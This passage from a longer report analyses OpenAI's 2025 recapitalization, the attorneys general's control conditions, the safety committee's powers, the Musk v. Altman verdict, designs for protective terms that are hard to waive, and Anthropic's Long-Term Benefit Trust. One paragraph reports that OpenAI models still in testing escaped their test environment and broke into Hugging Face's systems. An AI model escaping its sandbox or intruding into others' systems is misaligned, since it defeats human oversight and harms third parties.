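The new stake also has weaknesses. Issuing shares to new investors reduces the nonprofit's percentage, although it need not reduce the stake's dollar value if they pay a fair price. *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, an article from an incorporation service, reports that the company can issue about 5.5 billion preferred shares in several series. Preferred shareholders often get their money back before ordinary shareholders if a company is sold for a low price. If OpenAI's do, the nonprofit would receive less than 26 percent of the proceeds from such a sale.

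Finally, the model assigns no value to control, which the nonprofit partly gave up in the same transaction.

### The dispute over the price

The harshest critics treat the exchange as an expropriation. One of them, thezvi, estimates that the nonprofit lost more than $250 billion, and possibly more than $500 billion. The lower figure is plausible if most of OpenAI's value comes from a few extremely profitable outcomes, since the even-chance example above gives a loss of $236 billion. The higher figure is impossible at the October 2025 valuation of $500 billion. The nonprofit kept $130 billion, so it could have lost at most $370 billion even if it had owned the whole company. A loss above $500 billion requires a considerably higher valuation, such as the $1 trillion listing thezvi had in mind.

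The critics also dispute that OpenAI had to remove the old caps to raise money. thezvi argues that it could have sold uncapped shares to new investors without giving past investors hundreds of billions of dollars for nothing. The argument is financially sound, but Microsoft had to approve the new structure and had little reason to let new investors have uncapped returns while its own stayed capped. Half of SoftBank's money also depended on ending the cap, according to *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The caps on old investments ended because investors had the leverage to demand it, which explains the terms but doesn't show that they were fair.

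Altman defended the change in a May 2025 letter, writing that the capped structure had made sense when one AGI effort might dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". Competition would make enormous profits at any one company less likely. But if OpenAI had no real prospect of exceeding the caps, investors would have had little reason to insist on removing them.

Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, gave a better defense in *Built to benefit everyone*, writing that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". It can sell shares or borrow against them to fund work that would be of little use after AGI, such as safety research. The nonprofit would also receive more if OpenAI had only modest success. If OpenAI distributes $200 billion in total, a 26 percent stake brings the nonprofit $52 billion, compared with almost nothing under the old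 terms.

Taylor announced a $25 billion commitment to health and "AI resilience", which covers work to limit AI's risks and spread its benefits. He gave no schedule. EconoTimes puts the nonprofit's 2025 grants at about $41 million, though the nonprofit had held its shares for only two months of that year.

OpenAI adds that the nonprofit's board had independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. Both attorneys general also considered the price. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, hired the investment bank Moelis & Company as an independent adviser, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She named fair treatment of the nonprofit as one of her three aims, but her announcement doesn't include a valuation.

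California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) not to object to the recapitalization. He relied on OpenAI's representations, including that the exchange was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit, so his agreement is weak evidence that the price was fair.

Giving up the cap was probably a reasonable trade for the nonprofit if OpenAI becomes an ordinary large company, but a bad one if OpenAI becomes as rich as its founders imagined, which is the outcome the cap was designed for.

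### The attorneys general's conditions

The attorneys general won more on control than on price. Under OpenAI's December 2024 plan, the nonprofit would have run charitable programs in health care, education and science and left the business to a separate company. Jennings and Bonta opposed that plan, and the final version preserves several of the nonprofit's powers:

- *Choosing directors.* The nonprofit holds a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them.
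- *Safety and security.* On these issues the company's directors must consider only the mission, and may not consider shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest".
- *Halting releases.* The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the nonprofit's board. It can require safety measures up to and including halting the release of a model, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
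- *Major changes.* The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or its material assets, or issue most kinds of new shares that carry a vote on directors.
- *Access.* The company must give the nonprofit reasonable access to its research, models and staff without charge. If they can't agree on what the nonprofit needs, the nonprofit's board decides.

Zico Kolter, the computer science professor who chairs the safety committee, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. He can attend all of the company's board meetings and receives everything its directors receive. The company also had to adopt OpenAI's charter as the principles for carrying out its mission.

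The safety and security rule is narrower than the mission-first clause, which applied to every decision, but it is stricter within its scope because it forbids directors from considering profit at all. It is also in the company's certificate of incorporation, so it binds directors without relying on a notice that each investor signed.

Outside safety and security, directors have only the ordinary balancing duty of a public benefit corporation. Before the deal, *Not For Private Gain* had warned Attorneys General Bonta and Jennings that directors would have no primary duty to the mission unless the company's certificate created one. The attorneys general obtained that duty only for safety and security decisions.

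### What the board can refuse now

The nonprofit's board once managed the for-profit. It now appoints the directors who manage the company, and it can intervene directly only on certain subjects.

| Decision to refuse | Who can refuse it | Ground | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing an unsafe model | The nonprofit's safety committee | The mission alone | The committee must learn of the danger in time |
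| Releasing a product that harms society in other ways | The company's directors | The public benefit | They must also weigh shareholders' interests |
| Paying dividends | The company's directors | Business judgment | Same |
| Selling the company or changing its mission | The nonprofit's board | Its approval right | Lasts only while it holds the Class N shares |
| Commercial use of AGI | The safety committee | A safety or security risk | AGI alone is not a ground |

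Whether directors may weigh shareholders' losses depends on what counts as "safety and security". If tests show that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the committee can stop its release, and nobody may argue that the delay would cost shareholders $10 billion. If the objection is that a product will make users dependent on it or concentrate wealth, the company could call this a social question rather than a safety issue. Directors could still refuse to release the product, but they would then have to take shareholders' losses into account.

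The Midas Project, a watchdog group quoted by thezvi, expects OpenAI to classify decisions on pricing, partnerships, release dates and computing as business matters. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying. California's agreement defines what the rule covers partly through the safety committee's own actions and decisions, which could help the committee if it wanted to interpret its powers broadly. But the committee's authority comes from a September 2024 board resolution and a contract between the nonprofit and the company, neither of which is public.

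The board can no longer withhold a system from commercial use just because it is AGI. OpenAI once promised that the nonprofit would govern AGI, and Not For Private Gain calls the end of that promise "a poignant loss". Even if the board thought AGI was too important for any company to own, it would now need a safety or security reason to withhold it, and Microsoft would still have its license.

In one respect, the directors are freer to help a safer rival than they were under the old consent right, because the attorneys general made the company readopt the charter, which includes a promise to stop competing with such a rival and assist it. Not For Private Gain notes that the promise would have to be in the certificate of incorporation to bind the company legally, and it isn't. The directors could cite the charter to justify helping a rival, but probably nobody could use it to force them to.

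#### Replacing directors and the chief executive

The nonprofit alone appoints directors, but either it or a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove them. Without the nonprofit, the other shareholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If the nonprofit voted its 26 percent against a removal, about 90 percent of the remaining shares would have to support it. That would be hard to achieve, and the nonprofit would choose the replacement. Even so, investors could campaign to remove a director who repeatedly put the mission first.

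Dismissing the chief executive has become harder. Bylaws adopted in October 2025 require the votes of two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), which attributes this to an analysis by David Schizer, Musk's expert witness. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. On a board with eight outside directors, three could now block a dismissal. The nonprofit could replace those three first, but that would take time, and the board had very little time in November 2023.

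### How the nonprofit has used its powers

The safety committee has used its authority to do more than approve management's proposals. Not For Private Gain (2026) recounts Kolter's testimony at the 2026 trial that the committee had formally requested model delays twice, and that its requests for more information had held up other models. He said that nobody had pushed back. Neither he nor OpenAI has said when or why the delays happened, so outsiders can't judge how much OpenAI lost from them.

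In July 2026, OpenAI models that were still in testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part, and a week passed before OpenAI realized that its own models were responsible. A power to halt releases would have come too late to prevent the attack. The committee also oversees the safety of model development, but it isn't known whether anyone told it about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation.

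Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. Its members are part-time directors, who can halt a dangerous project only if the company's employees tell them about it. The company must provide the people and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board makes the final decision on what those are, so the board could give the committee its own staff without anyone's permission.

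#### The overlap between the boards

Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Kolter's later testimony partly answers this criticism. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* found the new arrangement largely consistent with the old one on paper, but noted that the two boards were nearly identical and that the nonprofit's directors mostly deferred to Altman.

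When the deal closed, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The nonprofit's board is supposed to supervise the company's directors and remove them if necessary, so the directors who sit on both boards oversee themselves. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance", which makes some sense, since separate boards might have less information or end up in a standoff during a crisis. California's conditions also require annual training for directors who serve on both boards and a majority of independent directors at the company, though the company's own board decides who is independent.

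The attorneys general gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to add a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. By September, OpenAI had not named one, according to Not For Private Gain. It had added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards, and each runs a company that is a prominent OpenAI customer. Two independent members could insist on information and put objections on record, but they would still be a small minority of the nonprofit's board.

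Bonta told Nolan that his office secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" and that charitable assets serve their intended purpose. Even thezvi, who condemned the price, was reasonably happy with the provisions on control and thought they would matter more than the money if they lasted. That is a fair judgment of the rules, but the people applying them answer to two organizations with different interests, and the nonprofit's 26 percent stake gives even its own board a financial reason to want the company to grow.

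### The stakes in late 2026 and the planned public offering

OpenAI has not published a full list of shareholdings since the recapitalization closed. The nonprofit's ownership percentage has probably fallen as new investors joined. Not For Private Gain put the nonprofit's stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026, which would be about 23 or 24 percent of a company worth $852 billion. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI is now seeking, the same percentage would be worth about $290 billion.

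OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff in August 2026 that the company would go public in 2027 or sooner, according to Dina (2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). EconoTimes now reports a target of the first half of 2027.

A public listing wouldn't by itself end the nonprofit's control, because its power to appoint directors comes from the Class N shares. Even if new investors diluted its stake to 10 percent, it would still choose the whole board. OpenAI has announced no change to these rights for an offering. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive an offering. Public investors may press for a conventional structure, and the agreement with California lets the nonprofit's board give up the Class N shares.

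## Who could enforce the terms and who could waive them

The nonprofit's board can give up the Class N shares because the nonprofit owns them, and OpenAI's older investment terms had the same weakness. They were contracts, so the parties could change them if they all agreed, and a single party could waive any right the terms gave it.

The investment terms protected OpenAI's board from investors, but they could not protect the mission if the board was willing to give them up. The mission-first clause stopped investors from suing directors for putting safety ahead of profit, and it gave nobody a right to sue directors for putting profit ahead of safety. The AGI exclusion was a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, so the two companies could drop it without anyone else's consent. Ending the return cap required the agreement of the nonprofit, which gave up its residual claim, and of the investors,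 who gained from the change.

### What charity law adds

A charity's directors have less freedom than the owners of a business, because they may not transfer charitable assets for less than fair value. The nonprofit's residual claim and its control of the for-profit were both charitable assets. If the stake the nonprofit received in October 2025 was worth less than the residual claim, its directors would have to justify the difference, perhaps by arguing that the nonprofit would get its money much sooner. An attorney general who found their explanation inadequate could ask a court to block the exchange.

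This rule works for assets that have a price, but the AGI exclusion had no obvious one. A charity that sold the logging rights to its ancient forest at full market value would lose the forest without losing any money. Charity law also requires directors to serve the charity's purpose, and that duty would probably stop the sale if the purpose was to preserve that forest. OpenAI's purpose is much broader, so its directors could argue that licensing AGI to Microsoft was part of a deal that benefited humanity overall. The attorneys general's 2025 conditions left that license in place.

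### Who could have gone to court

A court will consider whether a claim is correct only if the person bringing it has *standing*, the legal right to bring that claim. The table gives the usual American rules on standing and what each possible enforcer could have known before late 2024, while the contracts were secret.

| Possible enforcer | Standing | What it could have known |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit | Could sue as a party to the contracts | Everything, if its directors asked |
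| Attorneys general | Could sue to protect charitable assets and purposes | Whatever they demanded to see |
| Donors | Usually none, unless they attached conditions to the gift | Public statements and whatever OpenAI sent them |
| Employees | Could enforce their own equity agreements | The notice in those agreements, but not Microsoft's terms |
| The public | None | The charter and OpenAI's announcements |

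The nonprofit had the best information and the clearest right to sue, but the directors who would have had to challenge a waiver were usually the ones who had approved it. An outvoted director could have complained to an attorney general.

Attorneys general supervise charities because the public can't, but they choose their cases, and a citizen generally can't force them to sue. In 2019 they had little reason to ask for Microsoft's contract, since OpenAI publicly described a nonprofit in full control and didn't mention Microsoft's veto over mergers. OpenAI and Microsoft did not publish the terms of their 2021 and 2023 agreements, so critics had nothing specific to report to the attorneys general. The attorneys general could negotiate over the recapitalization because OpenAI had announced it in advance.

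The mission-first clause took rights away from employees without giving them any. An engineer who thought OpenAI was putting profit first could resign or report it, but could not sue to enforce the mission. Even senior staff might not know the terms. Dario Amodei, for example, learned of Microsoft's merger veto late.

Members of the public probably could not enforce the charter, which is a statement of principles and not a contract. An outsider can enforce someone else's contract only if the parties meant to give that outsider a right. Courts would be very unlikely to accept "humanity" as such a beneficiary, because anyone on Earth could then sue.

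### Musk v. Altman

A donor has a better case if the gift created a *charitable trust*, meaning the donor gave money for a specific purpose and the charity accepted it on those terms. Musk made this argument in *Musk v. Altman*, which he filed in federal court in California on August 5, 2024. The lawsuit is the main test so far of whether anyone other than an attorney general can hold OpenAI to its mission.

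#### The claims and the defense

Musk alleged that Altman and Brockman had taken the $38 million he donated and built an $800 billion business that abandoned the original mission, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). He sued for breach of charitable trust and for unjust enrichment, which means unfairly keeping a benefit. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach through its $10 billion investment in 2023. He wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

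The claim against Microsoft could have affected every investor in a charity's business. An investor that might have to pay damages for helping a charity breach its trust would want evidence that the board had good reasons to drop a protective term before asking the board to do so. OpenAI's contracts did not give Microsoft this reason to be cautious.

OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk attached no conditions to his gifts, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). They also argued that the gifts were not specific enough to create a charitable trust, and pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was worth roughly $200 billion (Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). If Musk attached no conditions, he had no trust to enforce, whatever OpenAI did later. The size of the stake is relevant to whether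 the nonprofit got a fair price, which is a separate question.

Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos. The comparison leaves out the nonprofit's continuing power to appoint the company's directors. But it is a good answer to the point about $200 billion, because a museum that had sold all its paintings could still be very rich.

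#### Why Musk lost

Musk had three years to sue, as Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) explains. His claim for breach of trust therefore depended on whether he knew, or should have known, about the alleged breach before August 5, 2021. OpenAI argued that he sued too late, since he had stopped donating directly in 2017 and it had created the for-profit in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was incomplete, or at least unknown to him, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the profit caps. That description of the deal is wrong, because Microsoft's return still had a cap.

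Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers twice refused to end the case early on this ground because the two sides disagreed about the facts. Some of the evidence weighed against Musk. He had received the for-profit's term sheet in 2018, and by 2020 he had publicly complained that Microsoft had captured OpenAI.

On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, including on his claim against Microsoft. They did not get past the first question on the verdict form. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and said a substantial amount of evidence supported it. When it came in, she was already hearing evidence on remedies from C. Paul Wazzan, an expert who had traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, about 3,500 times the amount Musk gave.

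The jurors rejected Musk's position on timing, but the trial left open whether OpenAI had broken a promise, whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, and whether Microsoft had aided a breach. William Savitt, who led OpenAI's trial team, went too far when he called the decision "substantive" and told reporters the jury had found that Musk's stories were "not facts". Musk's phrase, "a calendar technicality", is also unfair, since time limits stop people from holding a claim in reserve while others build and invest. Molo was more precise when he told Daily Journal that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust".

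Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The judge suggested that the appeal might be difficult, according to Fortune. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and the finding in this case concerned what Musk knew and when. If he won, the likely result would be another trial, not a ruling that OpenAI had misused his money.

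The outcome makes it hard for future donors to decide when to sue. OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft became public largely through this lawsuit, so a donor who sued in 2019 would have had little evidence. Waiting for better evidence would have risked missing the deadline to sue, because public signs of a problem can be enough to start the limitations period. The verdict does not bind the attorneys general, who were not parties to the case, but they had already agreed not to oppose the recapitalization.

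Delay also makes a breach harder to remedy. By 2026 thousands of employees and investors held shares in the company, and most of them had done nothing wrong. A University of Western Australia commentary suggests that a victory for Musk could have "neutered" OpenAI and shaken the AI industry. A judge would hesitate to order a remedy with such effects, even after finding a breach.

### Terms that would be harder to waive

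It would be much easier to stop the parties from weakening a term than to undo the change years later.

The easiest safeguard is to publish the contract. If OpenAI and Microsoft had published their 2019 contract, with prices and technical details blacked out, critics could have objected to the merger veto at once. But publishing the original contract isn't enough, because the parties can amend it privately. A stronger rule would require them to publish any change to a protective term before it took effect, perhaps 60 days ahead, and to notify the attorneys general.

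The contract could also require *consent from an independent third party*. The third party would have to sign the contract and have its own right to sue. Otherwise the lab and its investor could delete the consent requirement and the protective term together. The third party would also need its own money, and neither the lab nor the investor should choose its leaders.

Landowners use a similar arrangement, called a conservation easement. An owner who wants to keep a forest intact gives a land trust the right to prevent building there. The restriction goes into public records and binds later owners. If the owner took a federal tax deduction for the easement, the owner and the land trust generally can't end it by agreement. They need a court to find that changed conditions have made the easement's purpose impossible or impractical.

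An outside charity could hold a right to keep AGI out of any investor's license, much as a land trust can hold a right to keep houses out of a forest. Such a right would have prevented OpenAI from trading away the AGI exclusion in 2025. The charity would have a harder job than the land trust, because experts disagree about whether a system is AGI, whereas anyone can see a house.

A *special share* puts the protection in the company's certificate of incorporation, which binds every shareholder, including later ones. The protection is weak if the share's holder isn't independent of the company. OpenAI's Class N shares belong to a nonprofit, and nearly all of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. A separate holder with no stake in the company's profits would be less likely to give up the share, and the certificate could require a court's approval before it did.

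The lab and its investors cannot waive *conditions enforceable by the state* on their own. But an attorney general can agree to relax them, and a successor may have other priorities. The state also has to notice a violation. It can easily check whether a board has enough independent directors, but it would struggle to tell whether those directors ignored profit when they approved a model.

Of these designs, an outside holder with its own right to sue adds the most protection, because it doesn't depend on the good faith of either party to the deal. Publication would make it more effective, since critics could see if the holder stopped objecting.

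### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation with no nonprofit parent, so the fair-value rule for charitable assets does not protect its mission as it does OpenAI's. It has given a special share to an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its public offering, the trust generally elects and removes a majority of the company's directors. The trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the trust's single share has no expiration date.

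*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described a "failsafe" that let a supermajority of stockholders amend the trust arrangement without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would grow over time. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), loops found no such override in the company's certificate shortly before the offering and presumed that it was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

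The offering documents give the seven co-founders a single share with 50.1 percent of the general vote. Other employees receive a class of stock that lets them vote only on certain matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

If that is right, outside investors can't overrule the trust by themselves, which is better protection than OpenAI had in 2019, when Microsoft held 85 percent of the investors' votes. But founders and employees also own shares, and they may be as loyal to their chief executive as OpenAI's staff were to Altman in November 2023. If Anthropic's trustees chose directors who dismissed its chief executive, the shareholders most opposed to the dismissal might be the ones able to overrule the trust.

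### The cost of rigid terms

Investors pay less when a lab can't change a term that turns out badly. Suppose an investor would pay $10 billion for a stake in a lab that could renegotiate all its terms. If one term can't be changed and has a 1 in 5 chance of making the stake worthless, for instance by preventing the lab from raising money later, the stake is worth $8 billion. The lab may then fall behind rivals that made no promises. OpenAI could argue that it was in this position in 2025, when billions of dollars depended on ending the cap.

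A rule can also be wrong from the start or become obsolete. In the 19th century, Bryan Mullanphy left money to help poor travelers who came through St. Louis on their way to settle in the West. The settlers stopped coming, and a court had to approve other uses for the money. OpenAI's definition of AGI could also become obsolete because it is based on economically valuable work and might miss a system that is dangerous but commercially useless.

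An outside guardian adds another risk, because anyone whose consent a lab needs can demand something in return. Microsoft used its approval power this way in 2025. A guardian with no financial stake would have less reason to do this, but it could still be stubborn or badly informed, and a lab in a crisis might not have time to persuade it.

These are good arguments against terms that nobody can ever change, but they are much weaker against terms that a board can change with outside consent. A contract could let the board tighten a protective term alone, require outside consent to loosen it, and let a court break a deadlock. Under such a contract, OpenAI could still have lowered its caps for new investors, as it did, but it would have needed consent to let existing caps rise by 20 percent a year.

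Some changes would be hard to classify. The April 2026 amendment made it easier for OpenAI to share its models with a safer rival but also removed most of the remaining consequences of declaring AGI. A guardian would have had to decide whether the first change was worth the second, or insist that the companies separate them.
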